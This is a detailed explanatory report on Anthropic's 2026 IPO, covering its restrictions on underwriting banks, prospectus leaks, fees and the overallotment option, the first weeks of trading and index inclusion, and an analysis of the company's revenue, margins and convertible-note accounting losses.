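Anthropic guarded information closely, even from the banks it had hired to sell its shares. Two days after the IPO closed, the Reuters investigation *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (Wang and Vinn, 2026) described how the company had restricted the size of the bankers' teams, their access to documents and their future work. Its sources were several unnamed people close to the sale, known internally as Project Lantern. Anthropic and its lead underwriters, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, declined to comment, so most of what is known comes from people with complaints.

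### Small teams and watermarked documents

Anthropic told some of its 22 underwriters to assign no more than four bankers each to the deal and to choose senior ones. Banks usually assign more people to large offerings, including junior employees who build the financial models and check the numbers. One of Reuters's sources thought the limit was meant to prevent leaks and said the banks had found a way around it. The limit could only have partly reduced that risk, since four bankers at each of the 22 banks would still have meant 88 bankers working on the sale, along with the lawyers and accountants.

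Most of the banks also had to read the documents on NetRoadshow, an online service, instead of receiving PDFs. NetRoadshow recorded who opened each document and which pages they viewed. Each copy carried the banker's name as a watermark, so a photograph of a page could have revealed who leaked it. Bankers could not save copies, which one said made the work harder.

### Six months away from rivals

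Anthropic also asked some senior officers at the banks to sign legal documents barring core members of the deal team from working with rival companies for six months after the listing, until about 19 May 2027. The rivals included OpenAI, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the AI programming tool maker Cursor, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

Banks often work for competing companies, and normally handle the conflict with separate teams that are not allowed to share information. Sometimes they work for only one competitor instead. Wang and Vinn cite the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft and the property websites Trulia and Zillow, whose IPOs were small enough to need fewer banks. Anthropic needed so many banks that it could hardly ask all of them to turn OpenAI away, and some of the people involved said this was why it tried to bind individual bankers to exclusivity.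 Bankers and lawyers told Reuters that such broad exclusivity is rare in an IPO, especially when it applies to individuals.

The restriction was sensible, because a banker who had spent months with Anthropic's projections would take knowledge useful to OpenAI into the next deal. But it could also make it harder for OpenAI, which was considering a listing in 2027, to hire the bankers with the most relevant experience. The four-person limit would add to this difficulty, because it put senior bankers on the teams that Anthropic wanted to keep away from its rivals. One banker refused to sign, and said it was difficult to find people who could agree to the restriction when several of the rivals were planning share sales of their own.

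### The leaks

Anthropic had good reason to worry about leaks. On 28 September, four weeks before the prospectus became public, Reuters reported many details from a confidential draft. *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) summarized them the next day. The draft showed revenue of $4.6 billion and a net loss of $42 billion for 2025. Two customers had provided nearly a quarter of that revenue, and many of the largest customers had no long-term contract. The draft also contained a warning about "existential risks to humanity".

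The leak took away much of the benefit of filing confidentially and gave investors outdated information about a fast-changing company. The leaked draft listed $518 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments, while the amendment of 2 November listed $895.4 billion. The 2025 results also did not reflect revenue growth during 2026. Securities law limited what Anthropic could say publicly to correct the outdated information.

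The second episode began on the night of 9 November, when one of the deal's law firms sent the banks a PDF about selling shares in Canada, then sent another email asking them to disregard it because the price range and share figures were wrong. News reports gave the withdrawn terms as 866.7 million shares at $70 to $80 each. At $75, the middle of that range, the shares would have been worth $65.0 billion. Someone had probably started from that round sum and worked out the number of shares, which suggests that the figures came from an earlier plan rather than a typing error.

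The next day, Anthropic filed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or $61.1 billion at the midpoint, about $4 billion less than under the earlier terms. Investors who had heard the earlier terms could have taken the change as a sign of weak demand. If any did, it made little difference, since the final price of $83 was above both ranges.

The banks received the correct filing through NetRoadshow at around 2 a.m. New York time, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Came With Four-Banker Teams, Six-Month Rival Bans* (Faisal, 2026). They had a few hours to approve it before it went to the SEC.

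### Did the bankers have a point?

Bankers also complained that Anthropic was slow to share its financial projections, made last-minute changes and rushed them into approving documents. Some of this is normal for the job, and a bank that earns tens of millions of dollars from a sale can reasonably expect to review filings late at night.

The lack of time could also affect people who buy the shares. Under American law, investors can sue the underwriters if a prospectus contains a false or misleading statement about something important. The underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated the company with reasonable care, so they have a strong reason to check its statements. Investors benefit from this checking, but small teams, late projections and short deadlines make it harder to do well.

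The night of 9 November was probably less serious than it sounds, because most of the prospectus had been public for two weeks and the banks would mainly have been checking the price range, the share numbers and the tables that depend on them. The late projections are more troubling. Banks use a company's projections to judge its value and whether its plans are plausible, and they can't do either properly if the numbers arrive just before the sale. Still, the reported complaints are about how Anthropic ran the process, not about errors in the prospectus.

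Secrecy was a reasonable aim, but leaks continued after Anthropic introduced the rules. The rules also did not prevent the mistake of 9 November, because a law firm made it, using the type of file that Anthropic had tried to avoid. The watermarks and access logs at least gave Anthropic a way to trace a leak. The four-banker limit is harder to defend, because it left fewer people to check the documents and the banks evaded it anyway.

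SpaceX had been just as controlling in June, but in a different way. According to Wang and Vinn, Elon Musk's team told the banks how to market the shares and which kinds of investors to bring in. It gave some banks specific targets for orders, in some cases a few billion dollars. The banks agreed to underwrite the offering before they knew what SpaceX would pay them.

### What the banks earned

The underwriters of Anthropic's IPO earned about $550 million in fees, according to *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman and Morgan Stanley $113 million each in fees* (Chittum, 2026). Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each agreed to underwrite 20.5% of the base offering and received $113 million, compared with roughly $100 million each from SpaceX. If the banks divided the fees in proportion, JPMorgan and Citigroup would each receive about $55 million for underwriting 10%, and Bank of America would receive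 $16.5 million for 3%. The other 17 banks took on 36% between them and would receive an average of about $12 million each.

These percentages show how much of the stock each bank promised to buy, so in principle the fee pays the banks for taking a risk as well as for finding buyers. The risk was small in this case because the banks set the price only after collecting orders for about six times the shares on sale.

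The fee was 0.68% of the $81.3 billion base offering. SpaceX paid nearly the same rate, 0.67%, or $500 million on $75 billion. Anthropic's banks earned more in total because the sale was larger.

Medium-sized American companies have usually paid their underwriters about 7% of the money raised in an IPO, roughly ten times Anthropic's rate. Matt Kennedy of the research firm Renaissance Capital told Chittum that the banks made 30 to 40 times as much from Anthropic as from a typical IPO. That would imply a typical fee of $14 million to $18 million and, at 7%, a typical offering of about $200 million to $260 million. Anthropic's base offering was more than 300 times that size.

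A share sale 300 times as large takes less than 300 times the work, because the banks still prepare one prospectus and hold one roadshow, although they have to find many more buyers. Large companies also have more bargaining power. Visa paid its banks a much lower rate than most companies do when it went public in 2008, but that was still almost five times Anthropic's rate.

| IPO | Raised, including extra shares | Underwriters' fees | Fees as a share of the total |
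|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | $93.5 billion | About $550 million | 0.59% |
| SpaceX, 2026 | $86.25 billion | About $500 million | 0.58% |
| Visa, 2008 | $19.7 billion | $550.2 million | 2.8% |

Kennedy's description of the market helps explain why the banks accepted low rates and strict rules. There were fewer IPOs in 2026 than many people had hoped, but a few enormous ones made it a standout year for investment banks. A bank that refused Anthropic's conditions could not easily have replaced the income.

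### No fee on the extra shares

The banks used their option to buy 147 million extra shares, but this did not raise their fees. Jay Ritter, an emeritus professor at the University of Florida who studies IPOs, told Reuters that Anthropic and SpaceX had both negotiated to pay no fees on such shares. Chittum had written on the first day of trading that the banks could earn more than they had from Visa if they used the option.

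Anthropic's October prospectus still described the usual arrangement, in which the underwriters buy the extra shares at the offer price less their discount. Its closing statement of 20 November instead lists the full offer price, which supports Ritter's account. The banks earned 56 cents a share on the base offering. At that rate, the banks' waiver of the discount on the extra shares saved Anthropic about $82 million.

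The missing fee also changed what the banks could gain from the option. They had sold the 147 million extra shares for $12.2 billion. If the market price had fallen to $75, they could have bought the shares back on the exchange for $11.0 billion, which would have supported the price and earned them a profit of almost $1.2 billion.

Buying the same number of shares on the market at the first-day close of $97 would have lost the banks about $2.1 billion, so they bought new shares from Anthropic instead. Normally they would have earned their discount on these shares, but under Anthropic's terms they paid exactly what they had received for them and made nothing.

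### Was the early exercise opportunistic?

The banks had until 18 December to exercise the option, but they used all of it after one day of trading. Anthropic announced this before the market opened on 20 November, the second day of trading. The shares fell 8.5% that day.

A former head of equity capital markets at Bank of America called the early exercise "somewhat opportunistic", according to *Anthropic kept IPO bankers off OpenAI work for six months, Reuters reports* (Dina, 2026). The criticism is understandable because Anthropic got the extra money while its stock was well above the offer price, but its new shareholders lost a possible large buyer for the next four weeks. The price of a newly listed stock can move sharply in that period.

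The banks' decision to exercise the option early is harder to explain because they earned no fee for it. They also gave up the chance to profit if the shares fell below $83. Waiting would not have exposed them to a loss on these shares, because they could still have bought the stock from Anthropic at $83 if the price stayed high. Only Anthropic clearly gained from an early decision. The banks may simply have wanted to finish the deal, or to please a client that will probably need to raise more money.

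The banks' decision to exercise the option early is defensible. Underwriters often exercise it at or before the closing when an IPO has started well. The banks would also have had no reason to buy shares in the market on 20 November, because covering the extra shares at that day's closing price of $88.91 would have cost almost $6 a share more than buying them from Anthropic. The early exercise could have deprived shareholders of support only if the price fell below $83 by 18 December.

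SpaceX's shares show how limited this protection can be. They peaked at $201.80 on 16 June and first fell below their $135 offer price in mid-July, about a month after the IPO. By then, a 30-day option would have expired or been close to expiring, even if the underwriters had not used it.

### Could other companies get these terms?

Ritter said that SpaceX and Anthropic had enough market power to tell their underwriters "it's not going to be business as usual", but that most companies would not be able to avoid paying fees on the extra shares. He expects the large banks to treat nearly all other companies as before, with OpenAI as a possible exception.

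The order books support his view, because investors wanted far more of both stocks than was for sale. The banks therefore had much less persuading to do than usual. A company with less demand depends on its banks to find buyers, and is more likely to need their help if the shares fall after the listing. It would be in a weak position to ask them to handle the extra shares for free.

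## The first day of trading and the weeks after

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the $83 that the first buyers had agreed to pay the night before. They rose to about $115, fell to about $97 within half an hour, and closed at $97.17, 17% above the $83 price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). In after-hours trading they slipped to $92.60. Dina (2026) reported in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* that the Nasdaq Composite, an index of almost every company on the exchange, rose 1.5% in the first minutes of the day, but the index ended the day down 2.3%.

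About $15 billion of Anthropic stock changed hands in the first minute of trading, roughly twice as much as when SpaceX opened in June. Individuals traded about $772 million that day, the most for any IPO debut since Vanda Research began keeping count in 2012, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). That was about 5% of the first minute's total, so professionals must have done most of the trading. Almazora's *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (2026) noted that most clients who manage their own investments at Vanguard, the American fund company, stayed out of the IPO.

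### How an auction set the opening price

Only investors chosen by Anthropic and its underwriters could buy at the offer price. The next morning anyone with a brokerage account could place an order, including fund managers who had received no shares in the offering. The sellers were mainly investors who had bought at the offer price and employees, who could sell up to 10% of their holdings that day.

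Nasdaq opens a new stock later than the others, which start trading at 9:30. It first collects orders without carrying them out and publishes the price at which they would currently match. Once the orders stabilize, the lead underwriter tells the exchange that the stock is ready to trade. Nasdaq then picks the price at which the most shares can trade and carries out every matched order at that price.

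Suppose that at $105 buyers want 200 million shares but holders would sell only 60 million, so only 60 million can trade. At $118 holders would sell 180 million, but buyers want only 70 million. At $111.50 buyers want 135 million and holders would sell the same number. The auction price is therefore $111.50, where the most shares can trade. These orders are invented, but $15 billion does buy about 135 million shares at the opening price.

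That is about an eighth of the shares sold in the IPO. The opening price only had to match the keenest buyers with the holders most willing to sell, while the offer price had to be low enough to sell all the shares on offer. A large gap between the two prices was also no surprise, because before the open, traders in perpetual futures, which are bets on a price with no expiry date, expected a gain of about 25%.

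### What Anthropic gave up

The 980 million shares in the base offering closed at $14.17 more per share than the sellers had received. If the sellers had received the closing price, they would have raised another $13.9 billion, about $13.6 billion of it for Anthropic and $0.3 billion for its founders. Bankers call this money left on the table. It was about 25 times what the underwriters earned in fees. SpaceX gave up about $14 billion in June because its shares rose 19% on their first day.

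The figure depends heavily on the day chosen. At the opening price, the sellers gave up $27.9 billion. At the next day's close, they had given up only $5.8 billion, and by 24 November the shares were worth about $1 billion less than they had sold for. The calculation also assumes that investors would have bought all 980 million shares at the higher price, which nobody tested.

Companies usually accept some underpricing because buyers need a reason to take part. Investors who know little about the companies going public receive plenty of shares in the IPOs that better-informed investors avoid and few in the ones everybody wants, a problem economists call the winner's curse. If the average IPO were priced at its full value, these investors would lose money over time and stop applying. Fund managers also have little reason to tell the banks how much they would pay unless they expect a discount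 in return.

Anthropic's computing commitments make further share sales likely, so it also had reason to avoid a first-day loss. The discount cost its existing owners comparatively little. At $97.17 a share, the sellers could have raised the same $81.3 billion by selling 837 million shares instead of 980 million. The difference of 143 million shares is about 1% of the company.

The banks also had a reason to favor a low price. At the agreed fee rate, raising another $13.9 billion would have earned the 22 banks less than $100 million in total. The low price instead gave $13.9 billion in gains to investors, many of whom are the banks' regular clients.

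Someone who bought in the opening auction had lost $14.33 a share, or 13%, by the close. Those who bought in the first minute together lost about $1.9 billion on paper, if they all paid about $111.50 and held their shares until the close.

### The fall on 20 November

The shares fell as low as $83.05 on Friday, the second day of trading, and closed at $88.91, down 8.5%. The fall took $109 billion off the company's market value, according to *The Blame Game Has Begun Over Anthropic’s Turbulent Trading Debut* (Driebusch, Clark and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic and its advisers knew they were listing during the worst turbulence AI shares had yet seen. They and many investors had hoped a successful IPO would calm it.

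Several worries had built up over the previous month. Investors doubted that spending on AI, which some estimates put above $1 trillion for 2026, would pay off quickly enough. Interest rates were rising, which makes data centers more expensive to finance, and political opposition threatened to slow their construction. Nvidia was dealing with an espionage scandal and leadership turmoil.

Two more problems arose on the day of the listing, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic was supposed to save the AI trade. What went wrong?* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Hunterbrook Media, which bets against the companies it investigates, alleged that AMD firmware had turned up at companies blacklisted by the US. AMD said it complies with the law, but its shares fell more than 7%. A US House committee also released documents showing that officials had approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to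 Chinese companies. Investors feared the disclosure would lead to tighter export controls and lower sales in Asia.

By midday on Friday, the chip makers AMD and Marvell were each down more than 8%, and Nvidia and SpaceX were down about 6%. The S&P 500 and the Dow Jones ended the week in a correction, at least 10% below their peaks.

Driebusch and colleagues reported that some people blamed the IPO itself, citing poor planning by the banks and anger among fund managers who had been shut out. The second explanation is plausible up to a point. Managers who had received no shares had none to sell, but they were the obvious buyers, and they could refuse to pay $97 for stock that their competitors had bought for $83. Still, AMD and Marvell fell about as far as Anthropic did, so the IPO's faults are not needed to explain most of Friday's drop.

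### Below the offer price

The wider market explains less of Anthropic's fall the following week. On Monday 23 November, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive and its shares rose nearly 30%, leading a broad rally, but Anthropic slipped slightly. On Tuesday Anthropic fell below its $83 IPO price for the first time (Reuters, *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*, 2026). The shares went as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026).

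No clear cause for Tuesday's fall emerged at the time. Traders had begun to use options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price by a set date. Options can make money whether a stock rises or falls. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that almost 500,000 contracts were traded by noon and that traders disagreed about where the price would go next.

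The fall also strengthens the complaint that the banks used their option on the extra shares too early. If they had waited, they could have bought those shares on the exchange on 24 and 25 November. At Tuesday's close, the purchases would have come to about $12 billion, and they might have kept the price closer to $83. The shares recovered without this help and closed below the offer price on only two days.

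### The recovery

| Date | Closing price | Change on the day | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17.1% | +17% |
| 20 November | $88.91 | −8.5% | +7% |
| 23 November | About $87.70 | −1.4% | +6% |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −6.6% | −1% |
| 25 November | About $82.80 | +1.1% | Just below |
| 27 November | About $91.90 | +11.0% | +11% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | +28% |
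| 2 December | About $111.80 | Up | +35% |
| 3 December | $121.04 | +8.3% | +46% |

The approximate prices in the table are calculated from reported percentage changes. EconoTimes reported the gains of 27 and 30 November in *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) and *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The closing price of 30 November comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports. The Chinese financial daily 每日经济新闻 reported the record close of 3 December in its bulletin *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026).

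Investors who bought at the opening price of $111.50 and held their shares were down 27% at the close on 24 November. On 2 December, after nine trading days, the shares closed slightly above the opening price for the first time.

The wider market helped a little. On 27 November, investors returned from the Thanksgiving holiday and bought AI shares that had fallen sharply, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). But from the close on 25 November to the close on 3 December, Anthropic rose 46% while the Nasdaq Composite rose about 5%, so something more specific to Anthropic must have contributed. Demand from index funds may have been one cause, and the small number of shares available for trading would have magnified the effect of any new buying.

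On 3 December, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth $1.58 trillion, slightly less than Meta's $1.63 trillion, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). AI shares fell again the next day. OpenAI's revenue had reportedly stalled at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, and Nvidia was reportedly about to miss the deadline for its quarterly report. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that Nvidia lost 7.8% and the Nasdaq Composite 2.4%.

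### Index funds have to buy

An index fund holds shares in the companies on a published list, such as the Nasdaq-100, in the proportions that the list sets. When a company joins the list, the fund has to buy that company's shares, whatever the manager thinks of the price.

MSCI, whose indexes many international funds follow, added Anthropic as of the close on 30 November. The shares rose 15.9% that day, and purchases by these funds may have contributed. Those purchases can't explain the whole recovery, because the price had already risen 11% in the previous session and rose another 14% over the next three.

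Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, which covers the 100 largest nonfinancial companies on the exchange, before trading opens on Monday 21 December. New companies used to wait months for a place. Some index operators relaxed their rules before SpaceX's listing, and a company now needs only 15 trading days on Nasdaq to qualify for the Nasdaq-100. Funds usually buy just before such a change takes effect, in this case near the close on Friday 18 December.

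More than $800 billion tracks the Nasdaq-100. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) estimated that funds following the index would buy $6 billion of Anthropic stock, including $4.5 billion by Invesco QQQ alone. JPMorgan expects more than $12 billion, according to Parekh. The research firm Intropic, which counted index funds more broadly, estimated that by the end of the year they could buy up to 30% of the IPO shares, or about 338 million shares, worth $41 billion at the 3 December price.

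Parekh compares the fast entry rule to force-feeding geese, because people with retirement savings in these funds will buy Anthropic before it has any record as a listed company. The date is also public, so traders can buy first and sell to the funds at a higher price. The argument for the rule is that a list of Nasdaq's largest companies is misleading if it leaves out one worth $1.58 trillion. A longer wait would give savers several quarterly reports to judge by, though it would not guarantee them a better price.

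### The first analyst ratings

Needham, a bank that did not work on the deal, began its coverage on the first day with a "buy" rating and a price target of $150. A target is the price an analyst expects a stock to reach, usually within a year. Dina reported that the average target across five "buy" ratings was about $116, and that Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global had started coverage without a rating or a target.

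Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, reports that Canaccord set its price target on 24 November, as the shares fell below $83. Oppenheimer and Wedbush were also positive about the stock. By 3 December the price had risen above the average analyst target of $116, so analysts with targets near that level would have to raise them or stop recommending the stock.

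The underwriters' analysts had not yet published reports on Anthropic. They customarily wait 25 days after an IPO, so their first reports would come in mid-December, shortly before Anthropic joined the Nasdaq-100.

### The comparison with SpaceX

SpaceX's shares opened only 11% above their $135 offer price, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. They peaked in June at 49% above the offer price and did not fall below it until mid-July, as Wang and Vinn reported. Anthropic's shares, by contrast, fell below their offer price on the fourth day of trading, then climbed to 46% above it by the tenth.

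SpaceX also joined the Nasdaq-100 under the fast-track rule, for which it would have qualified by early July, but buying by index funds did not keep its shares above $135 for long.

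## The accounts: revenue, profit and loss

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion, thirteen times as much as a year earlier, and a net loss of $104.0 billion. The Associated Press reported that about $94 billion of the loss was an accounting adjustment related to the company's financing agreements. The business itself came close to breaking even and took in more cash than it used.

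| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Net result | Cash flow from operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | | About −$42 billion | |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | | |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | | |
| First half 2026 | $16.3 billion | −$0.7 billion | −$80.7 billion | +$3.9 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$23.3 billion | +$2.7 billion |
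| First nine months 2026 | $33.2 billion | −$1.3 billion | −$104.0 billion | +$6.6 billion |

Most of these figures appear in *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter operating loss and the third-quarter cash flow are differences between published totals. Auditors have checked the 2025 accounts but not the 2026 figures.

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business. The net result also includes interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial contracts. At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion through a credit line.

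### Where the revenue comes from

Customers who pay by use provided $26.3 billion of the nine-month revenue, or 79%, and subscribers provided the other $6.9 billion. Many of the customers who pay by use are software developers who build Claude into their own products. Opus 5.5, one of the more capable models, costs them $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may call a model many times during one task to read files, edit them and run tests. A customer's bill can therefore grow quickly even if the number of its employees using Claude does not increase.

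The roughly 11,900 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year provided 74% of revenue in the twelve months to September, an average of $2.2 million each. More than 1,900 of them spent over $1 million, according to Rijo. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, an average of about $230 each, which is slightly less than a year of the $20-a-month Pro subscription.

The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none accounted for more than 10%. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. In 2025, two customers provided nearly a quarter of revenue, so Anthropic has become less dependent on any single customer.

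Much of the growth came from customers that Anthropic already had, who spent roughly nine times as much as they had a year earlier (a net revenue retention of about 900%). Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, cautions that revenue tied to usage can fall as fast as it rose. Contracts would do little to prevent that, since at the end of September customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than Anthropic earned in the third quarter alone.

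Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its nine-month revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Stricter enforcement would reduce that revenue.

Comparisons with OpenAI need an adjustment for sales through cloud companies, which bring in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). On some sales through partners, OpenAI counts only its own share. If a customer pays $100 for such a sale and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would report revenue of $100 and OpenAI would report $80, though both would have $80 left to cover other costs. Anthropic's method makes its revenue look larger and its profit margin (profit as a percentage of revenue) look smaller.

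### What it costs to run the models

Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 57 cents for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.72 a year earlier. The figure fell to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 cents in the third.

These costs include training new models as well as answering customers' requests. The margin is much higher without training costs. In *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, Dina (2026) reported a margin of 80% on that basis, which suggests that Anthropic spends about 20 cents to serve a dollar's worth of usage. After the October filing, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo put the margin at 85%, presumably on a similar basis.

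A margin of 80% is good evidence against some skeptics' suspicion that AI companies lose money each time someone uses their models. But it is a poor guide to Anthropic's overall profits, because the company also has to keep paying for training to keep its customers. Businesses often use both Claude and OpenAI's models and move work between them when a better model comes out.

### How a company with positive cash flow lost $80.7 billion

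The first-half loss came mainly from the convertible notes Anthropic had sold to Amazon and other backers. Because these notes convert into shares at a fixed price, they become more valuable when the shares do. Anthropic records the notes as debt at their current value, so a rise in that value counts as a loss even though Anthropic pays nothing.

Suppose a lender gives Anthropic $1,000 for a note that the lender can exchange for 200 shares, at $5 each. For simplicity, the note is worth as much as the shares.

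| Date | Value of one share | Value of the note | Loss recorded | Cash paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | $25 | $5,000 | | |
| 30 June | $65 | $13,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| Day of conversion | $83 | $16,600 | $3,600 | $0 |

When the debt converts, the lender receives 200 new shares and Anthropic removes the $16,600 debt from its accounts. Anthropic has recorded losses of $11,600 since January without spending any money.

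In the first half of 2026, changes in the value of the notes and similar contracts came to $72.4 billion, and the operating loss was $0.7 billion. That leaves $7.7 billion of other non-operating costs, which Sacra does not itemize. Amazon recorded the same rise in value as a profit. Its second-quarter income included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its interest in Anthropic.

Mowshowitz puts "loss" in quotation marks and calls Anthropic profitable, because the loss came mostly from the company becoming more valuable. That is a fair description of the cash, but converting the notes dilutes the other shareholders. A fully diluted valuation already includes the shares that the notes can become, so subtracting the accounting loss as well would count that dilution twice.

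Mowshowitz also considered the notes effectively converted, but Amazon kept notes that can still become 1.55 billion shares. If Anthropic keeps valuing them the same way, each $1 rise in its share price will add about $1.55 billion to its losses. At the closing price on 3 December, the shares behind those notes were worth $59 billion more than at the offer price. Anthropic could therefore report another net loss larger than its revenue in the fourth quarter. A fall in the share price would produce a gain.

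### The third quarter

Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, but operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. An operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The amended prospectus, which Rijo quotes, attributes the loss primarily to $5.0 billion of computing capacity bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' charitable donations.

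Anthropic usually reserves computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). It would have had to order capacity for the third quarter of 2026 between January and September 2025. Its revenue over those nine months was $2.5 billion, less than a sixth of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic ordered too little, so it had to buy the rest at short notice and at higher prices.

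The $5 billion was the full price of computing capacity that Anthropic used, and only the amount above the long-term price was the cost of ordering late. Deutscher calls the whole sum a charge, which makes it sound like a penalty. The prospectus says that short-term capacity costs "significantly more" but does not give the difference. If it cost 50% more, the extra expense was about $1.7 billion, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion at long-term prices. If the $5 billion bill had been 11% lower, Anthropic would have avoided the loss. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion even at the short-term price.

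Nolan reported that Anthropic expects to replace this capacity at a lower cost through its long-term contracts. Until then, the high prices may continue to reduce its margins.

### Margins of −3%, 11% and 15%

The press reported three operating margins for the third quarter. One, −3%, follows standard accounting rules and is the $567 million loss divided by revenue of $17.0 billion. Another, 15%, is Anthropic's own adjusted figure. It leaves out $1.07 billion of stock-based pay and $1.96 billion of charitable contributions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses*. Adding these back turns the loss into an adjusted profit of $2.46 billion.

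The 11% margin predates the October filing. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gave it with revenue of $16.8 billion, which implies an adjusted profit of about $1.8 billion. Anthropic later reported an adjusted profit about $0.6 billion higher. Higher revenue explains at most a quarter of that difference, so the earlier figure must have been based on higher costs or a different definition of adjusted profit. The 11% was probably a preliminary estimate, and the 15% in the amended prospectus replaces it.

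The adjusted margin, which excludes the donations, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15%. The rest of the business therefore also became less profitable, most likely because of the expensive computing capacity. In dollars, adjusted profit still rose by about $0.3 billion.

Leaving out stock-based pay makes sense for measuring cash, and the adjusted profit of $2.46 billion is close to the quarter's operating cash flow of $2.7 billion. But without stock, employees would presumably want higher salaries, and shareholders bear the cost of stock awards as their portion of the company shrinks. That cost will probably grow, because at the end of September Anthropic still had $32.3 billion of stock-award expense to record. Spread over four years, a common period for such awards, that would be about $2 billion a quarter, nearly twice the third quarter's stock-based pay.

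### Run-rate revenue and reported revenue

Anthropic's most widely quoted sales figure in November was a revenue run rate of $81 billion, but its reported revenue for the twelve months to September was $35.3 billion. Reported revenue is what the company earned in a past period. A run rate is recent sales projected over a whole year, assuming they stay constant.

Anthropic calculates its run rate by adding the last 28 days of pay-by-use sales, multiplied by 13, to one month of subscription fees, multiplied by 12. If pay-by-use sales were $5.0 billion in 28 days and subscriptions were $1.33 billion in a month, the run rate would be $65 billion plus $16 billion, or $81 billion. An unusually busy four weeks that brought in another $100 million of pay-by-use sales would raise the run rate by $1.3 billion. Willison (2026) quoted the same formula from Reuters Breakingviews in May, so the method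 does not seem to have changed since then.

The prospectus warns that the run rate is not a forecast, that no outsider has verified it and that holidays can distort it. It can also include sales to customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its rules. Even so, it has matched reported revenue closely. Anthropic disclosed a run rate of $47 billion in May, and four times its second-quarter revenue was $46 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*). For the third quarter, Sacra gives a run rate of $65 billion in July, and Ehsan calculates $71 billion at the end of September. A quarter of their average is $17.0 billion, the same as the revenue Anthropic reported for the quarter.

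### Why growth slowed

Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, so the company's larger size only partly explains the slower percentage growth.

Growth appears to have slowed more sharply than the 47% increase suggests, because much of that increase had happened by July. The run rate rose only about 9% between July and the end of September.

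Lower prices explain a small part of this. Anthropic estimated that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52%. Mowshowitz puts more weight on competition. Users disliked Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and Anthropic's rules on retaining customers' data made its Fable model harder to sell. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use AI less in the summer. A shortage of computing capacity may also have limited sales, since Anthropic was paying extra for capacity in the same months.

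In October the run rate rose 14%, from $71 billion to $81 billion. This fits the seasonal explanation, though customers may also have preferred Anthropic's newer models. Mowshowitz had predicted that growth would pick up in the fourth quarter.

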